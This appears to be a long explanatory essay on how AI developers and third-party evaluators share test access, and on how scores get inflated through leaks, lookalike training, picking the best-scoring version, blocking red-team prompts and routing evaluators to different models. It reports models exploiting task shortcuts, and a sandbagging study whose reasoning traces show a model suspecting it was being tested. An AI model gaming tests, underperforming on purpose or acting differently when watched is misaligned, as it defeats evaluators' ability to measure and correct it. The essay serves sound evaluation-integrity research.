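Developers also fear that evaluators will take something valuable, by accident or on purpose. An evaluator who only uses an API never holds the weights, but can still learn some secrets from the model's answers. Bucknall and colleagues cite research that inferred facts about a model's internal design from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Such facts can be worth a lot, because better designs are estimated, in another source they cite, to halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose secrets put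 it 16 months ahead needs only a quarter of its rival's computing power for the same performance.

Extracting a model's design takes many systematic requests, so a developer has a reason to look for patterns in an evaluator's traffic. Bucknall and colleagues would rely first on legal agreements, and suggest that software might someday detect extraction from traffic patterns alone. Either approach would protect the developer without its staff reading the evaluator's questions.

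The risk is greater when evaluators work on-site, where they may see source code and training methods. AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take this knowledge to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. When METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had them accompanied on-site and gave them devices that never left the premises. These are sensible precautions against theft, but a company can in principle record everything people do on devices it issues.

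Developers can also cite secrecy to withhold almost anything. Apollo Research's agreement lets OpenAI hold back information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An outsider can't tell whether a withheld document really is sensitive. But OpenAI may request redactions only of confidential material, not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, according to Apollo's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

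Developers also want proof that evaluators stay within agreed limits. External testing often needs a safe harbour, a promise that the developer won't punish evaluators for doing things its normal terms forbid. If a developer lets an evaluator ask a model about dangerous biology for two weeks, it will want to know that nobody has stolen the account and that the evaluator's staff aren't using it for something else. Bucknall and colleagues accept this as a real need, and note that the developer may want the assurance during the test.

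The developer can get much of that assurance without seeing the content of the test. It can accept requests only from agreed network addresses, cap the number of requests and close the account on the agreed date. These measures wouldn't show whether an evaluator was asking only about the agreed subject, but the trusted third party from the mutual privacy example could help check that.

The Frontier Model Forum describes practices that its member companies use or have considered. Under "appropriate access", an assessor gets only the information it needs, and the developer's training data and weights stay protected. Under "security readiness", assessors must show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it, through strict data handling, confidentiality agreements and access controls. These demands are reasonable, but the Forum's principles don't cover how a developer should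 handle an assessor's secrets, such as unpublished test questions.

Developers can also protect themselves by refusing access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. Whatever the reason in that case, an evaluator who insists on complete privacy may end up with no model to test, and a monitored test can still find things that would be missed without any testing.

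### Better tests through cooperation

A developer usually knows its model better than any outsider, so it may be able to improve a test it can see. Anthropic made this argument in 2023, after ARC, now called METR, audited one of its models. When Anthropic read the final report, it realised that it "could have helped ARC be more successful in identifying concerning behavior" if it had known more about the audit's design. Bucknall and colleagues, who quote the remark, agree that developers often have the most relevant expertise.

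There is good evidence that knowing how to test a model matters. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives several examples involving the harness, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, remember earlier steps and retry after errors. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long interaction as it grows. An evaluator who left compaction out would have underestimated the model. The token budget also matters. When UK AISI raised the number of tokens available for a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at 100 million.

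Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get many of the same benefits if the developer told them more about the model. They admit that evaluators may spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows, but think the extra independence may well be worth the lost time.

OpenAI's playbook mostly supports this reply. The company gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance out of its models, and since GPT-5 it has shared reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate reasoning, with METR and Apollo. OpenAI can provide both without seeing the tests. To limit contamination, it also advises using private or newly made tasks where possible, which is easier if the developer doesn't store the tasks.

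OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run in Codex, its own coding agent. The reason is that people are likely to use the model through a similar interface, so a score from a bare-bones harness could be misleadingly low. The request seems fair as long as evaluators run Codex in addition to their own set-up. The harness is open-source, so evaluators can check what it does, and the model's requests go to OpenAI's servers whichever harness they use. But an evaluator with only a few days might run the baseline and have no time left for its own harness, in which case OpenAI would in effect have chosen how the test was run.

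Anthropic's remark also points to a compromise, since the company realized only after the audit what it could have contributed. An evaluator could run its test privately, then show the developer the design, take suggestions and run an improved version. Publishing both results would show how much the developer's help changed the outcome. But this takes longer than many evaluators are given, and the developer will have seen the test by the end, so the evaluator can't safely use it on the next model.

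Whether cooperation improves a test also depends on what the developer wants from it. Anthropic was describing help in finding concerning behaviour. A company about to release a product would see the same test design but might prefer that the evaluator found no such behaviour.

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by purpose. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them. In supplementation, they add expertise or staff to the developer's internal work. The developer knows the tests in both cases, so seeing the assessors' work does little to reduce their independence. A robustness assessment is different because the assessors choose their own methods, and its value comes from their separation from the developer. Even the Forum, the developers' own industry body, says that adversarial testing can reveal weaknesses that tests agreed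 in advance might miss, which is an argument against showing the developer such tests beforehand.

### Records for settling disputes

When an evaluator and a developer disagree about a result, both need a record of what happened. The developer may suspect that the evaluator used the wrong settings or a broken task. The evaluator may need to prove that the model gave the reported answer.

Such records can change a result considerably. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People who reviewed the runs found that the model had sometimes exploited shortcuts instead of doing the work, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning traces, unlike its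 scores, showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52 per cent of those samples and in none of the comparison samples.

In both examples the evaluator did the reviewing, so the examples support keeping good records and giving evaluators access to them, but they don't show that the developer needs its own copy of the test. UK AISI's investigation in July is similar. The institute arrived at the figure of 19 actions by reviewing all its runs with software and expert readers, and it disclosed the faulty prompts itself.

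A developer can reasonably object that this depends on the evaluator's honesty. If an evaluator altered a transcript to make a model look dangerous, the developer would want its own evidence. But a log that only the developer holds depends on the developer's honesty, because the evaluator can't tell whether it is complete.

The evaluator could keep the full text of each request and answer while the developer keeps only a cryptographic hash of each, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character does. In a dispute, the evaluator would hand over the relevant transcript, and anyone could recompute its code and compare it with the developer's. The other questions would remain private. A developer could still test guesses against the codes, so this wouldn't hide questions taken from a public benchmark. The evaluator would also have to trust the developer to delete the text,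 as with zero data retention.

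## How can a test the developer has seen be turned into a better score?

Evaluators use a test score to predict how a model will do on questions that nobody has prepared it for. If the developer has seen the questions, or has only learned the scores, the result can improve while the model's general ability stays the same. There are four main routes:

- The developer trains the model on the test questions.
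- It trains the model on paraphrases of them, or on lookalikes, which are new questions made to resemble the old ones.
- It tests several versions of the model and releases the one that scored best.
- It blocks the exact prompts a safety tester used, so that the tester's next run finds nothing wrong.

A developer could do any of these on purpose. The first three also happen easily by accident, and even the fourth can result from an honest attempt to fix a problem.

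### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can answer 40 per cent of questions of this kind. If 30 of the questions get into its training data, and it then answers those 30 correctly 95 per cent of the time, it should get 28.5 of them right (30 × 0.95) and 28 of the other 70 (70 × 0.40). Its expected score rises from 40 to 56.5 per cent, although it has improved only on those 30 questions.

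In symbols, let p be the true success rate, f the share of questions that leaked, and m the success rate on leaked questions. The expected score S is then:

S = f × m + (1 − f) × p = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.565

The evaluator sees only the score of 56.5 per cent, but can check it by writing 100 new questions of the same kind and difficulty, which can't have leaked because they didn't exist when the developer trained the model. The model should score about 40 per cent on these, 16.5 points lower. If the evaluator assumes that the model answers 95 per cent of leaked questions correctly, it can also estimate what share of the original test leaked: f = (S − p) / (m − p) = 16.5 / 55, or 30 per cent.

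Chance makes this comparison less reliable. A model with a true rate of 40 per cent will usually score between 30 and 50 per cent on 100 questions. A true gap of 16.5 points would be statistically significant by the usual test only about seven times in ten with 100 fresh questions, and about nine times in ten with 400. If only ten questions had leaked, the expected score on the original test would be 45.5 per cent, and a fresh test of 100 questions would rarely detect the gap.

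The gap might also exist because the new questions are harder. The evaluator can check this by giving both tests to an older model whose training ended before either test existed. If the older model does equally well on both, difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

A fresh test loses its value quickly. Once the evaluator has sent the 100 new questions through the developer's API, the developer could use them to raise its score, just as it could with the old ones, unless it actually deletes them.

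### Training on the questions

A developer can train on test questions without anyone intending it, because training sets are far too large for people to read and the questions can enter them in several ways. An evaluator might try a few questions in an ordinary chat account that allows training on its conversations. A researcher might publish transcripts that contain the questions, and the developer's next crawl of the web would collect them. Or the developer might store an evaluator's API requests and later draw training data from the same store. Bucknall and colleagues worry about this last path, arguing that logging an evaluation set makes it possible to train on it. The questions are useful even without the answer key, since the developer can have people or a stronger model write the answers.

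Outsiders can rarely tell from a model's answers alone whether it has seen a question before. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The drawing looks impressive, but GPT-4 may have trained on a public forum thread of TikZ animals. To find out, outsiders would have to search the training data, which closed developers seldom allow.

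Bucknall and colleagues argue that developers could train on logged tests and have an incentive to do so, and their argument doesn't depend on any known case. Two well-documented disputes about developers and test material, over the benchmarks FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena, both involve data that the developers received by agreement. Neither shows a developer taking a safety evaluator's questions from its API logs and training on them. Proof of that would be in the developer's own logs and training data, so an outsider would probably learn of it only from a leak, a lawsuit or an audit.

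### OpenAI's copy of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, and has both the statements and the solutions for all but a 50-question holdout set.

Epoch disclosed this late. Its contract limited what it could say, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal. He also said that OpenAI's commitment not to train on the problems was "a verbal agreement". OpenAI employees had meanwhile publicly described FrontierMath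 as "strongly held out". OpenAI denied using the data to guide development of its o1 or o3 models.

The holdout set was supposed to make trust unnecessary, because Epoch could compare a model's scores on problems OpenAI had and problems it didn't have. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the statements of the 50 held-out problems, and that Epoch would withhold only the solutions.

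Epoch's later figures support him on this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists OpenAI as having all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI could have paid mathematicians to solve the other 53 or used them as models for similar problems. The separation was much better in Tier 4, the hardest, where OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely.

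The scores don't look like those of a model that had memorised the problems OpenAI had. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, it solved seven of the 28 problems OpenAI had (25 per cent) and 11 of the 20 OpenAI didn't have (55 per cent). Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, five of them held out.

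These comparisons could easily miss a moderate leak. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, a measured gap of 10 points is compatible with a true advantage of about 25 points on the problems OpenAI had, or with a small disadvantage. The comparison also assumes Epoch's two sets are equally hard.

OpenAI's servers also received the 20 held-out problems, because Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 twice, first in OpenAI's web app and then through the API. After that, the problems were secret only to the extent that OpenAI didn't keep or use them.

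A newer Epoch test consists of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ended before then can't have learned a solution. Published solutions will get into later training data, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved at each model's training cutoff. This works for mathematics, where people can check an answer they couldn't have found themselves, but few safety tests have questions like that.

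### Practising on lookalikes

Developers can try to keep tests out of their training data by filtering out exact copies of known questions. This filter misses paraphrases with different names and numbers. Lookalikes are even harder to catch because they may share no text with the originals.

A new test may not expose training on lookalike questions either. In the worked example, a developer that trained the model on thousands of similar questions might raise its score to 55 per cent on both the old test and a new test of the same kind. That score might be deserved, if the model has learned the skill the test was meant to measure. To find out, the evaluator has to test the same skill in a different form.

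The best evidence on how much practice helps comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and sets the chance that model i beats model j at π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Here the test consists of users' prompts, which developers receive by taking part. A developer that serves its own model over an API gets every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can ask for only 20 per cent of the data involving it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data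 and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. Entering more models brings in more prompts. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants of their own instead of one, their share of the prompts they could have collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and that they began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objected that open models make up 40.9 per cent of the data, not 8.8 per cent. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9 per cent) separately from open-weight ones (29.7 per cent), and the two add up to 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

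Last month's prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. In about 197,000 single-turn conversations that reached Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025, 20 per cent of each month's prompts, on average, were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the December prompts, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January.

To measure the effect of practice, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena (0, 30 or 70 per cent). Each copy then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a public test that the Arena's organisers built from users' questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

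| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate on ArenaHard, which uses Arena-style questions, rose by 112 per cent in relative terms, but its score on the MMLU exam fell slightly.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the 112 per cent is not evidence of gains on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6 per cent correlation with human rankings from the Arena. But a test's results can match human votes closely for ordinary models and not for a model trained to do well on it. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve results on questions from the same source without any general gain, but not how much it would change a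 large model's public rating, or that any company trained on the data. Singh and colleagues call it "likely" that companies do, given the value of a high ranking.

Arena doesn't regard this as a leak. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, it still gives developers of unreleased models conversation data "to help them improve their models", according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. This can be defended on the grounds that the prompts come from people who want good answers, and a model that learns to give such answers serves them better. A safety evaluator couldn't make the same argument, because its questions are only a small sample of the dangerous requests it worries about.

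A more recent result may also involve practice on lookalikes. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. This was the highest score up to then, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder reported that the researcher Guanghan Ning ran the model on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller gain over the previous model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

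Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. A developer could get this result without trying to beat a particular benchmark, if it decided its model was weak at games and bought more of them to train on.

Data companies can cause the same problem without sharing any test questions. Some sell training data to developers and also publish rankings of the developers' models. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) simulated two such companies that kept their tests secret. GPT-4o stood in for one company's human annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other's. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o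 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each compared the two copies on 805 new questions.

The Claude annotator preferred the copy it had taught 60.9 per cent of the time, and the GPT-4o annotator preferred the copy it had taught 50.7 per cent of the time. This was a small simulation that used AI models in place of people, and the copy Claude taught may have been better. Still, the two annotators rated each copy noticeably differently, so a model can score better by learning its judges' preferences even if it has never seen their questions.

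### Choosing the version that scores best

A developer can raise its score without seeing the questions if it learns the results. Suppose it has ten equally good versions of the model in the worked example, each with a 40 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. Their scores on the 100-question test will differ by luck, and the best of the ten will average about 47.5 per cent. The best of 27 will average nearly 50 per cent. If the developer publishes only the best score, readers will think the model is seven to ten points better than it is. On a fresh test, the chosen version would score about 40 per cent.

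Versions differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is often a better model too. Developers have to choose one version to release, and choosing by score is the obvious method, so this kind of inflation can happen without bad intent. Whoever publishes the score also needs to count how many versions were considered, a number outsiders usually can't know.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in a single month before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten over the first three months of 2025. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for it, about 100 rating points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. On the Elo scale, which chess also uses, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of contests.

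Their live experiments are easier to interpret. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena answered that the simulation's numbers came from an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, enough to win about 51.6 per cent of contests, and expected that gain to disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores don't really differ.

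This last point is correct but doesn't address the criticism, because a developer could turn random error into a higher score by picking the luckier of two identical copies. Fresh votes do address it, because they work like the fresh test in the worked example. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the developer had privately tested more than ten models at once. Under the stricter 2026 policy, the score of any model tested anonymously before release stays preliminary until the model has enough votes from after the release.

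New votes don't reveal the scores that developers chose not to publish. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the Arena's first public response didn't address this. He argued that if a company tests dozens of models and shows only the best, everyone else loses useful information about how good that company is at building models. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants. Under the 2026 policy, the Arena still shares private variants' scores only with the developer.

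The Llama 4 launch also showed that a high-scoring version can differ from the one the public gets. The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Arena then added the publicly downloadable version.

Selection can also happen inside a single result. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran one model on all the public games, reran every game that scored below 80 with a second model, and kept the higher score for each game. They state this rule and note that ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. Much of the gain may come from their software, but keeping the better of two attempts raises the average score even if the second model is no better overall than the first.

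### Blocking the prompts a tester used

A developer can improve its result on a safety test by blocking the bad answers the testers found. Suppose a red team finds 50 prompts that get dangerous help out of a model (the numbers here are invented). The developer reads the prompts, either in the team's report or in its own logs, and trains the model or a classifier to refuse them. When the team runs the same 50 prompts again, none of them works. If the team had reworded them first, 35 might still have worked. The second run therefore measures how well the developer blocked those 50 prompts, and is little evidence of how safe the model is.

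The developer may have acted in good faith. Red teams report prompts so that developers can fix the problem, and a company that regularly retrains its classifiers on flagged requests could block a tester's prompts without knowing that a tester wrote them. It would still be misleading to present the second result as evidence that the model now refuses such requests in general.

A red team can report half of its successful prompts to the developer and save the other half for the retest. If the saved prompts work much more often than the reported ones, the developer has fixed only the examples it was shown. This check fails if the developer already has all the prompts in its logs.

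A filter can greatly change a model's score even when the model stays the same, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers screened prompts for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering, and either sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or refused them. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56 per cent when Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch.

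These classifiers blocked whole subjects for all users and weren't aimed at any tester's prompts. But Anthropic could adjust them at any time, so an evaluator who repeated a test a month later might get a different score from the same model. A narrower filter aimed at a few known prompts would be much harder to notice, because ordinary users would never run into it.

### ARC Prize's defences

The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles, has published one of the more detailed sets of precautions against this. Its *Official Testing Policy* sorts the puzzles into three levels of secrecy. Anyone can download the public tasks. The Semi-Private set is unpublished, but the foundation sends it to companies' APIs to test their models. Only a few trusted people have access to the Private set, which the foundation uses for a competition among open-source programs.

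The foundation requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every company whose model it tests, and signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. It admits that some tasks may still leak over time, so it calls the set "Semi-Private". It keeps web search off because a model's searches could spread the tasks across the web.

Some of the foundation's rules also help against version-picking. It tells companies not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback while they develop a model, because it doesn't want its benchmark used as a development tool. It publishes its result for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, and sponsors can't delay or suppress the result. Several AI labs donate money or computing credits. The foundation lists its donors and says they get no access to unpublished tasks.

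About once a year it releases a new version of the benchmark, so that attention moves to tasks that haven't been through anyone's API. This limits how long a leak can matter, but the new version can't serve as the fresh test in the worked example, because that test has to match the old one in kind and difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 is interactive, unlike the first two versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first version at its highest reasoning setting and 30.2 per cent on the third at a slightly lower one, but nobody could tell from that drop whether the first version had leaked.

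### The gap as an alarm

To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on the public and Semi-Private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models tend to score higher on them than their ability warrants. If Semi-Private tasks leak, scores on them should catch up, so ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of a leak.

The gap between a model's public and Semi-Private scores can also narrow without a leak. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on the public tasks and 40 per cent on the Semi-Private ones. If 30 per cent of the Semi-Private tasks leak, as in the worked example, its Semi-Private score rises to 56.5 per cent and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 3.5. A later model that had really learned to solve 56.5 per cent of the unseen tasks, and still scored 60 per cent on the public ones, would have the same gap. The gap also has to shrink as scores approach 100 per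 cent. When Opus 5 scores 97.5 per cent on the Semi-Private tasks, its public score can't be more than 2.5 points higher.

The difference in difficulty between the public and Semi-Private sets also varies by version. The public tasks are easier in ARC-AGI-1, and the two sets are close to equal in ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so the foundation expects higher scores on the Semi-Private set. A leak of Semi-Private games would then widen the gap.

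Early results didn't follow the expected order. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.78 per cent on the Semi-Private ones, according to Zeng and colleagues. Sol may have benefited from training on the public games, or it may have been lucky, since the public set has only 25 games. When the foundation verifies outside submissions to ARC-AGI-3, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the two scores. A model with Sol's Semi-Private score could score nearly three times as high on the public games and stay within that range.

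Practice on lookalike tasks can raise both scores and leave the gap between them unchanged. So the gap is most useful for detecting one kind of leak, in which particular Semi-Private tasks get into training, and only while scores are well below the maximum. The foundation calls the gap "informative" and doesn't claim that it proves anything. The foundation's main protection is still companies' agreement not to keep the tasks.

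### Why ARC Prize did not test Claude Fable 5

That agreement was the problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 under its 30-day rule. A verified ARC Prize score requires running the Semi-Private tasks, which would have left a copy of them in Anthropic's storage. The foundation declined to run its verified tests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, it said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Other evaluators also withheld their proprietary prompts from Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis and Vals AI published scores for it.

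There is no sign that Anthropic wanted the puzzles. Grids of coloured squares were also unlikely to trigger a classifier for cyberattacks or biology, so the copy would probably have been deleted after 30 days. The risk of a leak from one test was small.

The foundation still had good reasons to refuse. It can't take a task back after a leak, and it uses the same Semi-Private set to compare models from many companies. If one developer could keep the tasks for a month and its rivals couldn't, every later comparison between them would be open to doubt. Because the foundation refused, the public had no verified ARC score for one of the strongest models available.

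Anthropic withdrew the model three days after its release for unrelated reasons, so the disagreement was moot for a while. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement after the model returned. In July The Decoder reported that ARC Prize put "Fable-class" models near 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Someone may have run one of them, but it isn't possible to tell from the figure alone which tasks they used or on what terms.

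ARC Prize resumed testing Anthropic's models and published verified Semi-Private scores for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The 30-day rule doesn't cover Opus 5, so the foundation could test it without giving up its own policy, which still requires zero retention from every provider.

Anthropic's later concessions might let the foundation test a Fable model on its own terms. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the foundation could store the text itself, which comes close to testing without giving Anthropic the questions. But Anthropic's software would still scan the stored puzzles, so the foundation would have to decide whether an agreement written to prevent storage allows it to keep its own copy.

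## Can a developer recognise an evaluator and answer differently?

An evaluator's result is useful to the public only if the public gets the model that the evaluator tested. A developer could secretly send the evaluator's requests to a different model, or to the same model with different instructions. This practice is called model substitution. It requires the developer to identify the evaluator's requests and handle them differently, and both are easy to do on its own servers.

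Most evaluators identify themselves to the developer by using accounts in their own names. Before a model's release, they reach it through an endpoint (an address for requests) that only testers can use. When the developer lifts classifiers or rate limits for an evaluator, someone at the company has to add those exceptions to the evaluator's account, which in effect creates a list of evaluators.

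A developer can still recognise an evaluator that has no special arrangement with it. Software can match public benchmark questions word for word, and repetition is another clue, because few ordinary customers send the same question ten times in a row.

A developer could treat an evaluator differently with little extra work, because companies that run large online services commonly route requests by account, for example to try a new version on a few customers first. One more routing rule would send an evaluator to a different model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a motive for doing this, since the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an audit. For example, a model that refuses anything slightly risky would do well with a safety tester but annoy paying customers.

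No public evidence shows that a developer has secretly done this to a safety evaluator. Companies in two other industries have done something similar.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2015 in the United States with engine software that detected when a car was on a laboratory test stand. According to a notice of violation issued by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in September 2015, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the car ran its full emissions controls. On the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

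The cars passed laboratory tests, so those tests didn't expose the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. It expected the cars sold in America to be clean and hoped to show them to Europe as an example. Instead, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

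The engineers published these results in May 2014. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year, and the company admitted what the software did only after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The EPA told all carmakers that it would add tests and would not say in advance what they were, and the European Union added an on-road test.

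A developer can learn to recognise a public benchmark, much as a carmaker can learn to recognise the official driving test, because both have a fixed form. In both cases, evaluators can test under conditions the maker doesn't expect and see whether the result changes.

Unlike the engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars, evaluators of a closed model never hold the product. The engineers could drive the cars anywhere, and other researchers later extracted the engine code and worked out how it cheated. Evaluators' tests run on the developer's servers, even when they imitate ordinary use. The developer can also recognise a test more easily than Volkswagen's software could, since it can look up the name on the account.

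### Uber's Greyball

Uber's Greyball tool is a closer match, because Uber also ran its service from its own servers. In March 2017 Mike Isaac reported in the New York Times that Uber had used Greyball for years to avoid officials in cities that restricted or banned its service. Uber staff looked for people who kept opening and closing the app near government offices, payment cards linked to institutions such as police credit unions, and the cheap phones that officials bought for undercover work. Once Uber had tagged an official, the app could show that person cars that didn't exist, or no cars.

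Isaac learned about the tool from current and former employees, who also shared documents. Within a week Uber said it would stop using Greyball against regulators. The city of Portland, Oregon, later investigated and found that Uber had refused 29 ride requests from its officers in December 2014.

The officials had posed as ordinary customers and Uber still identified them, so evaluators who use ordinary accounts may be identified too. Uber had defended the tool as a way to refuse people who broke its terms, including people who meant to harm drivers. AI developers also have good reasons to link suspicious accounts to each other, and software that does this would also work on evaluators' accounts.

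But an official who suspected a trick could look up and see real cars in the street, or compare screens with another passenger. A slightly weaker answer from an AI model, however, looks like any other answer. Uber was also avoiding officials who could shut it down, whereas AI developers mostly invite their evaluators and can turn them away.

### Routing that the developer discloses

Sending a request to a different model is not deceptive if the developer tells the user which model answered. Anthropic did this with most of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Those classifiers also flagged attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers (distillation).

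How the user finds out depends on the product, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The chat apps name the model that replied. The API blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the customer has chosen automatic fallback, when the response records the switch instead. In some other interfaces the fallback is always on, and the session's records list it as an event.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions with any fallback below 5 per cent. Evaluators encountered fallback more often because they ask harder and riskier questions than most customers. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a composite index of model performance, saw fallback on about 8 per cent of its tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On Agents' Last Exam, the share was about 35 per cent.

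*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses long professional tasks, such as financial modelling and engineering design, that experts supplied from their own work. It reports the share of 152 public tasks that earned full marks. The evaluators ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could hand over to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. Claude Code recorded the handover in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work.

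| System | Tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Those it did alone | 22.8% |
| Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 | Those its safeguards diverted | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, with or without Opus 4.8 | All | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex | All | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | All | 15.8% |

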